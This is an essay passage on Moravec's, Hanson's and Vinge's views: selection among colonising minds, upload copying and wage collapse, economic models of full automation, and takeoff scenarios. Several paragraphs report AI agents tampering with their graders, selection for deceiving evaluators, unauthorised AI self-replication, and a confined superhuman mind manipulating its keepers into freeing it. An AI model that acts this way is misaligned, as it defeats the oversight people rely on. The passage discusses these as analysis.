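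Moravec's other safeguard is a "constitution" inside each mind. He suggested that Exes would divide their make-up into a detailed design, which they change often, and a constitution of basic principles, which they rarely change and deliberately don't question. No simulation can show what generosity or aggression leads to over millions of years, so it is prudent to keep principles that have worked for a long time. Former companies would therefore keep much of corporate law, and former humans would mostly stay decent. But Moravec also said that constitutions would vary a little and that the more effective ones would slowly spread. Constitutions therefore delay selection but don't end it, and a decent one lasts only if decent Exes do about as well as the rest.

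### Burning the cosmic commons

Moravec described selection in space without calculating anything. Hanson built a model, mainly because of a puzzle in astronomy: the universe is very old and very large, yet no aliens have come here and the stars seem to shine unused. He sent a summary to the Extropians list in March 1998. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what a wave of settlement would look like after it had been spreading for so long that selection decided who was at the front. He assumed that:

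- settlers send "seeds" between "oases" such as stars, and nothing travels faster than light;
- whoever lands at an empty oasis first gets it, since it's hard to enforce a claim against seeds moving at a good fraction of the speed of light;
- colonies act independently, and their values differ or can change;
- technology has stopped improving, and (in the basic version) all oases are alike.

A seed lands and grows into a colony for s years. The colony then spends what it has on new seeds, which fly a distance x at speed v. Leaving out the time needed to stop, one generation takes T = s + x/v years. The expected number of seeds that survive the trip is

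G = R(s) / (C × A),

where R(s) is what the colony owns after s years, C is the price of one more seed, and A is how many seeds must set out for one to survive. In the full model, C also depends on how fast and how hard the seeds are, and A on those and on the distance.

Suppose G is 3 at the front, so each colony founds three more. One colony could send out fewer seeds a little earlier, still replace itself, and reach the next stars before anyone else. Its descendants would soon be the new front. Others could do the same until G fell to 1. The front therefore consists of the colonies with the highest average speed, x/T, at which they can still replace themselves.

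Take stars 10 light years apart, seeds that fly at half the speed of light, and a trip that only one seed in a hundred survives. A new colony owns the price of one seed and doubles its wealth every ten years. Three families of colonies set out in the same direction:

| | Years of growth per stop | Seeds launched | Seeds that survive | Distance after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves as soon as it can replace itself | 66 | 100 | 1 | 1,160 light years |
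| Spends half its wealth on other things | 76 | 100 | 1 | 1,040 light years |
| Waits in order to multiply | 100 | 1,024 | 10 | 830 light years |

The family that waits has by far the most children per colony, but those children are heading for stars that others already own. The family that spends half its wealth on art, research or pleasant lives is delayed only ten years at each stop, but that is enough for it to lose its place at the front.

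At the front, ninety-nine of every hundred seeds die on the way, so almost everything a colony builds is lost in flight, and tougher seeds are extremely valuable. If better armour halves the rate at which seeds die per light year, only ten need to set out, and a colony can spend up to ten times the resources on each. Hanson supposed that settlers who fall behind would keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the front. They would use whatever allows fast growth and ignore most starlight and the bulk of each star's mass, which yield returns too slowly. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. A wave like that could have passed our solar system long ago, but it should have left used-up oases and wrecked seeds, which astronomers have not yet found.

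Hanson acknowledged that he had not considered property rights among the colonies and had said little about later, slower waves of settlers with other values, who might make good use of the trunks. Sandberg questioned the premise that colonization would proceed by many short hops. He and a co-author had earlier calculated that a small fraction of one solar system's resources could send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Direct launches would involve few generations, so selection would have little time to work. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can usefully fly, so beyond some point using more resources adds no useful speed.

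In Sandberg's model, when two equally informed groups start from the same place, the richer one wins. If that is right, the settlement of the universe depends largely on who is rich at the start, when laws may still have some force. Sandberg warned that nobody can enforce coordination over such distances, so bad ground rules at departure could lead to enormous waste.

### The general argument

Moravec's Exes and Hanson's settlers are two cases of one argument:

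1. Minds differ in their aims and habits.
2. Their copies and successors inherit these differences.
3. Some of the differences make a kind of mind grow faster.
4. Nobody is able to stop the faster-growing kinds.

If all these premises hold for long enough, the fastest-growing kinds end up with nearly everything. They needn't be cruel or want to win. The first three premises are close to the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

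**Variation.** Very intelligent minds might all arrive at the same best design. They might also trade improvements so freely that separate lines of descent blur together, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich expect of AI in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). Either would leave little variation for selection to act on. But a mind can buy its rival's engine without adopting its rival's purposes, and Moravec thought that Exes would grow more diverse while constantly exchanging design tips.

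**Faithful copying.** A machine that designs its own successor may produce something quite unlike itself. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from an equation that George Price published in 1972:

change in the average of a trait = effect of selection + average difference between parents and offspring.

Suppose half of a population are spreaders, which leave three successors each, and half are savers, which leave one. If successors resemble their parents, the share of spreaders rises from 50 to 75 per cent in one generation. If half of all new designs are spreaders regardless of which type made them, the share stays at 50 per cent, because the second term cancels the gain of 25 points. Harris shows that when machines design their successors, reproductive success need not rise and can even shrink towards zero.

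He also proves that it does climb to the highest level within reach if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of unchanging copies. Minds with lasting aims have a reason to make such copies. Uploads would copy almost perfectly, so selection could act on their values too. Moravec proposed his constitutions to preserve decency, but they would also pass from one generation to the next with little change, providing the inheritance that selection requires.

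**Differences in growth.** Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), imagined happy "Eudaimonians" alongside "Locusts" who want only to expand, and asked how big an advantage the Locusts would have. According to Tomasik, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued a year later that anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reasons as a Locust to gather resources now. A patient altruist therefore expands as fast as a Locust and does good later, so selection favours patience rather than selfishness.

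This reply is strong if settlers can keep what they claim, because altruists could then race at the frontier and spend resources freely on the worlds behind it. But if neighbours absorb anyone who slows down, altruists can never safely start spending. Tomasik accepts that some altruism would survive, but expects it to remain a minority value because many selfish agents are patient too.

### Who could stop it?

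In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton could end the competition. People still decide which AI systems to run and copy, which Boudry and Friederich compare to domestication. Breeders of dogs and cattle have chosen docile animals, and companies can choose obedient software even in a ruthless market. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, the opposite of selfish.

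The comparison assumes that breeders can see what they are choosing. Pilgrim's second market paid for answers without checking them, and it bred agents that were cheap and nearly always wrong. Harris proves that if fooling human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success beyond its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. But AI systems can manipulate tests too. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

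The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Their *Evolvable AI* (2026) warns that AI could move from the first to the second. Boudry answered that they overstated how close the danger was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) points out that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting security holes, though it agrees that evolution did not produce this ability. The three want people to keep complete control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) adds that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

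The two sides disagree mainly about how likely it is that superintelligent machines will reproduce without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be a grave danger. A runaway AI today would still need computers and electricity that people own and can switch off, so the fourth premise is weak for now.

Moravec's Exes would have their own mines, factories and sunlight without having to escape, because voters would tax the firms until they moved their research off the planet and would pay ambitious people to leave. The last good chance to control either group would come before launch, when inspectors could still examine a research division's built-in law or refuse an emigrant permission to go. An inspection would protect Earth only as long as the division kept that law, and Moravec expected the division to rewrite itself.

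## Hanson's uploads: why wages fall while wealth grows

In Moravec's forecast, people lose their jobs because engineers learn to build minds. Hanson thought the same could happen even if engineers never learned how, as long as they could copy existing minds.

Hanson's argument depends on intelligence staying scarce until uploads arrive. He expected people to have wonderful tools before then, but almost every product would still take a good deal of human work. Most wealth would therefore consist of people's ability to earn, and even very rich people would keep working. He contrasted this with a world where people have loyal human-level AIs. Having them would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, so hardly anyone would need a job. Because trained minds are so valuable in his scenario, the first person able to copy one would have a very profitable business.

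### The contract lawyer

Hanson's example is an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her painting, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start without them. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy can earn enough as a lawyer to cover some minimum standard of living.

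The copy can start with no money. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, a lender can advance the price of a new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from her wages. As long as pay covers her minimum and the repayments, one more copy is worth making. Each new copy competes with the other lawyers, so pay falls until another copy is no longer worth making.

Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but wages would fall almost as fast. Suppose a few uploaded lawyers will make copies for 8,000 crowns a year and all the others want at least 50,000. When pay falls to 50,000, the others stop copying. The few keep copying until pay falls to 8,000. By then there are more lawyers than ever, nearly all of them copies of those few, and human lawyers have lost their work.

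Hanson added in a footnote that wages fall only if there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep wages high. If only one lawyer were willing, and all her copies obeyed a family rule, she could limit their number and charge a monopoly price. He expected some families to do this to recover the cost of training, much as a software company charges more than it costs to make another disk. If several families compete, each gains by making a few more copies than it promised.

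In trades where no upload is trained, lenders could pay to train one and earn their money back from its copies. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies. He also thought a family of identical minds would do worse in creative work, but might do better in contract law, where customers value a standard product with a known reputation.

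### A thousand workers for every one

Suppose pay is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of workers. A country has a million workers who each earn 60,000 crowns a year, and uploads raise the number of workers to a billion. That is a thousandfold increase, and the cube root of a thousand is ten, so pay falls to a tenth of what it was, or 6,000 crowns. But the total wage bill rises a hundredfold, from 60 billion crowns to 6 trillion.

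As the number of workers grows, pay per worker falls and total wages rise for any exponent between zero and minus one. With an exponent of minus three quarters, for example, a thousandfold rise in workers cuts pay per worker by a factor of nearly 180, while total wages grow more than fivefold.

Who gains depends on who owns the loans. If each upload spends 4,000 of its 6,000 crowns on hardware and power, pays 1,000 in interest and keeps 1,000, nearly a billion uploads pay almost a trillion crowns in interest every year. If the million humans own the lending firms in equal shares, each receives about a million crowns a year, far more than the 54,000 they lost in wages. If a tenth of the humans own all the firms, those people receive ten million each. Everyone else has at most 6,000 crowns a year, although food and rent used to take a large part of a 60,000-crown wage.

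Hanson himself stated that most people who don't upload would get richer if each held about the same mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and if a large part of upload wages went to repaying loans. Actual ownership is far from this. The poorer half of American households own only about 1 per cent of company shares, and many people's most valuable asset is their ability to work.

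Hanson wanted financial institutions that would let people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. If a 30-year-old nurse sold a tenth of her future wages and uploads later lowered nurses' wages, the buyer would bear a tenth of the loss. But the people who most need this insurance would have to buy it while uploads still sound like science fiction, because investors would pay little for future wages once they expected uploads. Hanson advised readers to diversify into mutual funds and real estate, or to save more if they couldn't.

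### Values suited to hard lives

Hanson thought selection would push uploads' wages down to bare subsistence, even though few people today who would make productive uploads would agree to work for so little. Such selection is slow among ordinary humans. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a tiny minority. But the copy of an upload is an adult with a profession and all of the original's values, so uploads who accept low pay multiply as fast as factories can build brains for them.

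Lenders would speed this up. They want borrowers who will repay, so they would look for capable people who need very little and still find life worth living. Hanson concluded that the values of a few unusual originals would soon dominate.

Hanson expected the winning lineages of uploads to be those that earned the highest return over the long run. They would keep any leisure that made them work better and give up "frills" that didn't, so he did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. A family that copied itself just because it liked company would grow quickly for a while and then run short of money.

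Hanson expected attitudes to death to change too. A copy might take on a venture that will probably fail, and then be unable to pay for its own brain and face eviction. Many people would call that dying, but others might see it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since the original would carry on. Hanson expected selection to favour people who took it lightly. He also expected very few children, since raising one takes decades and copying a trained adult takes almost no time.

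The lawyer's consent gives copies some protection, because she makes a copy only if she expects its life to be worth living, but it doesn't protect stolen copies. Hanson warned that if pirates stole even one copy of an upload, millions more copies might be tortured into slave labour. He imagined uploads with skulls that self-destruct if someone breaks in.

### Tax them, don't ban them

Hanson expected voters to be horrified by machine people with strange values who undercut their wages. He opposed a ban partly because, without a world government or strong treaties, some other country would go ahead. He also thought delay would make the change more abrupt and less fair, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the first uploads would therefore run faster and cost less to copy. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people uploaded might fill nearly all the jobs before anyone else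 could compete.

If politicians had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax uploads and copying and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. In the country with a thousand uploads for every human, a tax of 54 crowns on each upload, less than 1 per cent of its pay, would replace the 54,000 crowns that each human had lost. Hanson pointed out that if each upload counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

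Hanson thought an upload revolt was unlikely. Short people could kill all the tall people, he wrote, but they don't, because blond people might be next and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live and work with ordinary people and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. Sending uploads into space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property would make them a separate class that was more likely to rebel.

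Differences in speed would make this mixing difficult. Hanson described a human-shaped upload 7 millimetres tall that thinks and moves about 260 times as fast as a person. A human's ten-second sentence would seem to it to last three quarters of an hour, so its closest friends would probably not be humans. Shared institutions are a more promising safeguard. Uploads who lend to one another need courts that enforce debts, and a court that let them seize human savings would make every other claim less secure. But this would deter them only if seizures might spread to other groups, and uploads could easily limit seizures to people with biological bodies.

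### When machines stop helping and start replacing

The 1994 essay contains no equations. Hanson announced a formal model to the Extropians list on 30 September 1998 in a message titled *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and members discussed it in early October. He later changed "Assuming" in the title to "Given", and writers often cite the paper as Hanson (2001), about three years after he announced the model. The model applies to any machine that can do a person's job, whether upload or AI.

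In the simplest version, as Hanson set it out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U.

A is the general level of technology, K is capital such as factories and education, and M is ordinary computers. L is labour, made up of human labour H and the labour U of machines that can replace humans. Ordinary computers multiply the value of labour, so more of them make each worker more productive, whereas machine workers add to the number of workers and so compete with humans.

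In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is αY/L. Before there are any machine workers, this is αY/H, and wages rise whenever output grows faster than the population. Meanwhile computers get cheaper. An investor who buys a machine worker at price P gives up the interest on that money, and also loses value as newer machines get cheaper. The machine therefore has to earn

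(interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × P

every year. If this is more than the human wage, nobody builds machine workers. Once it drops to the human wage, investors build them in such numbers that both humans and machines earn exactly this amount. From then on wages fall with the price of computers.

Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, a rate of about 35 per cent a year. A machine that can replace a worker initially costs 1.6 million crowns, and the human wage starts at 45,000 crowns and rises by 2.8 per cent a year.

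| Year | What a machine worker must earn | Human wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720,000 | 45,000 |
| 4 | 180,000 | 50,000 |
| 7.4 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| 10 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| 14 | 5,600 | 5,600 |

For seven years the workers in this example have no reason to worry, because their pay has never been higher. In practice, faster growth would probably push up the interest rate. If the rate rose to 50 per cent, wages would fall about two years later.

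Hanson chose figures he considered cautious: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5 per cent a year and general technical progress of 1 per cent. Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. Over ten years at that rate, a person who keeps a fixed share of the world's capital becomes about ninety times richer, while the wage falls to a thirty-second of what it was.

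To keep a fixed share of total wealth, people must save as large a fraction of their income as everyone else does, and selection among uploads favours savers. Suppose that all capital earns 50 per cent a year, and that humans spend a fifth of their return while uploads spend a tenth. After twenty years the humans are more than 800 times as rich as before, but their wealth relative to the uploads' has halved. Hanson accepted this outcome, and wrote that people who don't want many copies should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

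In one of his variations, customers insist on human service for some things, perhaps for status, and this keeps 5 per cent of output going to human labour. Wages then rise with the economy again. Growth is slower, but output still doubles every 27 months. Wages in the model can therefore depend on tastes that are hard to predict, such as whether rich people will still want human waiters.

In another version, machines take over one type of job after another, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Wages can keep rising only if the human advantage in the remaining jobs grows fast enough to offset falling computer prices. If that advantage has a ceiling, wages eventually fall. Even in a job where one human is worth fifty machines, the advantage lasts only about eleven years if computer prices halve every two years. Hanson calculated that machines could go from doing a quarter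 of all types of job to three quarters in four years, if the human advantage were three times as large at the second point as at the first and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year.

Growth became much faster when Hanson let technology improve with experience. Shifting less than one percentage point of output from human labour to computers then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and shifting a full point left no steady growth rate. Hanson told a list member that economists agree less about models of this kind and can get a wider range of growth rates from them. He kept to the slower-growing version so that nobody could blame his results on an odd choice of model.

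### Slaves, wars and a ruling elite

Joe Jenkins, a member of the list, asked why the paper assumed that the machines were slaves. Hanson replied that it didn't, and that slavery would not affect his results. Another member, Mike Lorrey, objected that enslaved machines would turn humanity into an aristocracy living on unpaid work. Hanson answered that this might be so but didn't contradict anything he had said. Both were right, because the model determines what a machine worker earns but not who keeps it. A free upload keeps what is left after paying its debts, while the owner of an enslaved one takes everything above its running costs.

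Yudkowsky left aside his own objections and recommended an essay by the physicist Mark Gubrud, "Nanotechnology and International Security". In the passage Yudkowsky quoted, Gubrud argued that fully automated weapons production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because both would feel pressure to strike first. Hanson's model contains no wars, and in 1994 he had seen no clear military consequences beyond the general risks of rapid change. His own growth rates suggest that he should have worried more. If a country switched to machine workers three years before its rival, its size relative to the rival would more than triple in those three years, and the rival would know this in advance.

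In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes made the best-known attack on Hanson's scenario, calling it a "dismal, elitist utopia" in which a few very successful uploads rule over a mass of poor ones. The two argued about it by e-mail in 2006, and a journal that Hughes edited published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007).

Hanson answered that his essay contained no ruling elite. He had discussed inequality among humans and how many copies each upload would have, but had said nothing about wealth differences among uploads. His scenario was compatible with a few owners or with many. He also denied having dismissed redistribution, since he had proposed a tax. Hughes had misread the essay, and he eventually accepted that Hanson had meant to forecast, not to recommend. But Hughes also argued that technological change never brings equality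 by itself, and Hanson's assumption about diversified assets is not an answer to that.

Hughes preferred a guaranteed income, and praised Moravec for wanting a universal pension. Hanson asked who would pay whom. Uploads would be poor if each counted as a person, but a family of a million copies would be very rich if it counted as one. Humans would have far higher incomes than uploads, but would also cost far more to keep alive. Hughes wanted to move money from rich to poor however one counted, and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

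They disagreed more sharply about wages. Hughes wanted limits on copying, and laws that would reserve, say, 30 per cent of an upload's processing time for its own purposes. Hanson replied with an example in which running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year, but he can secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and none of them will report him. To stop this, inspectors in every country would have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise upload wages tenfold at most. Hughes agreed that enforcement would take global governance, but thought that cheap surveillance might make it affordable.

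A moral disagreement lay behind this, and economic facts cannot settle it. Higher wages for uploads mean fewer uploads, and Hanson thought it a loss when lives worth living never begin. Hughes thought that only existing people have rights, so society could limit copying without wronging anyone. If Hanson is right, a large population of poor, hard-working uploads may be better than a small, comfortable one.

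The novelist David Brin, whom the journal invited to comment, thought Hughes had blamed Hanson for something Hanson had only predicted. But he also thought Hanson's world would contain predators, because the first uploads to discover how to live off others would multiply fastest. Hanson's model leaves out both theft and war, and its uploads get rich only by working and lending.

### The Age of Em

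Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016) ("em" is short for brain emulation). Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) describes the same basic economy, with subsistence wages, families of copies and humans who live on their investments. Hanson expected the book to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held.

The biggest change was in the speed of growth. Hanson noted that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to produce as much machinery as they contain. With more innovation, he thought, an em economy might double every month, week or even day, compared with 18 months in his 1998 model. If a human's savings grew as fast as the economy, doubling every month would multiply them about 4,000 times in a year. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, each month would feel like more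 than eighty years, so the era would not seem like a boom. Hanson expected it to last a year or two by the calendar, or thousands of years for typical ems, before something else replaced it.

In 1994 the copies were mostly permanent workers, but in the book many exist for a single task of about an hour, because workers tire and an employer can start again with a rested copy. In Alexander's example, one em takes a holiday every day, and each morning a company makes a thousand copies of it, which work for 24 hours before the company deletes them. Every copy remembers almost constant leisure, though nearly all the ems are working at any moment.

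Hanson also saw some ems as potential allies for humans. An em can retire cheaply by running slowly. If a year at normal speed costs $100, an em with $10 in savings can run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year, which 1 per cent interest would cover indefinitely. Like humans, these slow retirees would have savings to protect and little to offer as workers. Hanson hoped that they, and rich ems generally, would defend property rights for fear of losing their own.

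Alexander's strongest objection concerns editing minds. Hanson allowed for small "tweaks" to an em's brain, such as suppressing its sex drive. Alexander asked why employers would stop there when they could apply something like a permanent stimulant or take control of the part of the brain that produces pleasure. This possibility weakens the defence that ems like their lives. The contract lawyer's judgement of whether her copies' lives would be worth living no longer protects them once an employer can adjust that judgement.

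Alexander also doubted that uploads would come first. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had moved towards human-level ability in twenty years. They answered 5 to 10 per cent, so he concluded that human-level AI was centuries away. Surveys of AI researchers gave much shorter times. For brain emulation, Hanson was content with a rough guess of a century, based on a few enthusiastic articles. The evidence so far supports Alexander, since AI has advanced enormously since 2016 and nobody is close to emulating a human brain.

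The wage argument still holds for AI, because it needs only workers that are cheap to copy. Wages could fall even further, since a program may have no minimum living standard, and its pay can then drop to the cost of hardware and power. The argument about values changes more. Hanson expected lenders to search among existing people for those content with little, whereas AI companies try to train the character they want and may not need to wait for selection to find it.

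### What recent models say about full automation

Economists showed little interest in Hanson's model when he wrote it. He recalled in 2007 that colleagues had warned him it would harm his career. Many economists now study the same question, usually with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in place of uploads. Most expect full automation to raise output greatly and shrink labour's share of it, but they disagree about whether wages would fall.

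Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, explains why. The wage bill is output multiplied by labour's share, so if the share falls to a hundredth and output rises two hundredfold, workers earn more. The result depends mainly on two things. One is whether machines replace people perfectly or still help them a little. The other is returns to scale, meaning whether doubling all workers and machines doubles output. It may less than double if land and minerals stay the same. His formulas give the following results for 100 workers who suddenly share the economy with machines equal to 10,000 more:

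| Assumptions | Formula | Wage before | Wage after | Labour's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect replacement, constant returns | Y = machines + workers | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Imperfect replacement, constant returns | Y = (√machines + √workers)² | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| Perfect replacement, decreasing returns | Y = √(machines + workers) | 100 | 10 | 0.5% |

Hanson's model belongs in the last row. Machine workers are perfect replacements for human ones, and his exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He chose decreasing returns partly to keep his growth figures cautious, but this also made his wage forecast gloomier. Wages in his model would still have fallen with constant returns, because computers keep getting cheaper while factories don't, so each worker, human or machine, has less and less equipment to work with.

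Trammell considers constant returns a fair approximation for now, because natural resources account for a small share of today's costs. Restrepo (2025) assumes constant returns in *We Won't be Missed* and reaches a fairly hopeful result. In his model, a person's wage ends up tied to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of income goes to zero as computing power grows, but total wages never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines that some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, the economy would not have been using its workers efficiently, which contradicts the assumption of competitive markets.

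The guarantee covers workers as a group, so individual workers can still lose a lot. If a new program suddenly automates the last task that only translators could do, they lose their scarcity premium. Restrepo also notes that the proof fails if production needs some other scarce resource. The people in the zone, for example, would have to outbid data centres for farmland.

For this reason Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic about the long run. Better technology can make up for scarce land and energy only for a while. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is surely impossible. When progress slows, more AGIs mean less land and energy per worker. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduces the number of workers.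 With AGIs that need less energy than a human, wages can stay below human subsistence. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling that low is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

A common reply is that the principle of comparative advantage will always leave humans something worth doing. Hanson answers that the principle guarantees humans can gain from trade, but that the gain can be smaller than the price of food.

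In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that wages depend on whether there is a limit to the complexity of tasks humans can do. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. If there is no limit and automation is slow enough, wages may rise for ever. This is close to Hanson's question about whether the human advantage has a ceiling. Like Hanson, they make an exception for human service. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, quotes their case for "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, which a society could reserve for people to keep labour scarce. Trammell argues that their estimate of how low wages would go rests on an arbitrary mathematical choice, but this doesn't affect their point about complexity.

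The results of 2026 models also depend on their assumptions. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall if AI replaces labour perfectly and rise if the two complement each other, although labour's share falls in both cases. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive even as automation spreads to nearly every task, provided machines make the remaining human work productive enough. In one set of simulations in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages rise and then lose the whole gain as workers crowd into fewer tasks. Spirlet (2025) reported in *Business Insider* on a Brookings Institution paper in which wages also rise and then fall.

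Hanson's forecast is therefore compatible with automation raising wages today. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in all twelve industrial countries they studied, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay. They credit the falling labour share with 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But by their estimate, wages would fall if labour's share kept declining below that level.

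Different workers may pass the peak at different times. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026), American output is 32 per cent higher by 2030, but wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have without AI. Hanson's guess that janitors would outlast programmers fits this pattern.

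His main claim, that most people could gain while wages collapse, also has new defenders. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for it in *Life after work*, on the blog of Mechanize, a company they founded to automate work. They point out that people have other income, such as returns on investments. The economist Bryan Caplan had summarized Hanson's view on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon thought that growing populations make people richer, and Thomas Malthus thought that they keep people poor. One of Caplan's readers objected that land rents would soar, so humans who owned no land might be unable to afford housing even if food were cheap.

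Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that labour's share of income will probably approach zero, without taking a position on whether wages rise. Most people would then depend on what they own or what the state pays them. Trammell thinks redistribution could become easier, because high taxes can discourage productive people from working but don't make robots work less. Robot owners can still move their robots abroad or hide them, as John Smith hid his copies.

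## Vinge: one superhuman mind or many

Hanson's wage argument works only if uploads can be counted as separate workers. A thousand copies of a lawyer are a thousand workers, each with her own loan and brain to pay for. Moravec's scheme likewise needs separate companies that voters can tax and split up. Vinge doubted that minds far above the human level would stay separate. He also wrote mainly about competition among people before the machines arrive.

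### Rivalry among humans

Vinge thought that if superhuman machines are possible, people will build them, even if every government fears the danger. He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans the next step only ensures that somebody else takes it first. Hanson used much the same argument against banning uploads, but he also analyzed wages and loans. In his 1993 essay, Vinge didn't describe an economy of machines, and he mentioned lost jobs only as a sign that the Singularity was getting close.

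Rivalry also affects what kind of machine people build. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested keeping superhuman devices behind physical barriers or strict rules so that people could safely examine and use their results. To show why confinement would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have almost two years to think for every minute of theirs, and would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competing humans would favour the more dangerous model.

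The argument about rules depends on who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Suppose rules cost a bank's trading program a tenth of its profits, while an unrestricted program has a one in five chance of ruining the bank. The bank would choose the rules if it had to bear the loss, but might not if most of the loss fell on other people. AI companies today sell models that refuse some requests, and customers buy them, so a restricted product can survive in the market, although these restrictions inconvenience most customers very little.

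### A runaway that could start almost anywhere

Vinge thought one of the four routes to superhuman intelligence, "intelligence amplification" (using computers to make people smarter), was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers. He also thought the Internet might bring on the Singularity first, so the first superhuman mind might not be a program.

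Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer, but could not. One of his reviewers pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one, because humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly.

Vinge's reason for expecting a fast change applies to every route to superhuman intelligence. Natural selection tests ideas in the world, which takes generations. People can imagine what would happen instead, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still, so progress should speed up again by a similar amount. In a message to the Extropians list, Hanson read this as a claim that faster processors, whether brains or computers, bring faster progress. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the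 past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

That is a good objection to a simple link between processor speed and growth. It is weaker against Vinge's own case, because he was writing about machines that would do all of the work. Twentieth-century computers could not decide what to simulate or what to conclude from the results. People did both, and their speed determined how fast the work went.

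In his 1998 replies to commenters on his idea, Vinge still expected the transition to be "superfast". He hoped for a soft takeoff, which he considered far safer. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race. He imagined two states with military programs, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology, until the race shrinks to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this could end in extinction, whereas he doubted that weapons of mass destruction would even slow technical progress much.

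In the same replies, he cited Moravec's forecast as an example of a soft takeoff, so he evidently saw it as different from the scenario he expected.

### Minds that merge and split

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs very fast, like Hanson's tiny upload. A strongly superhuman mind is a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce a single human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

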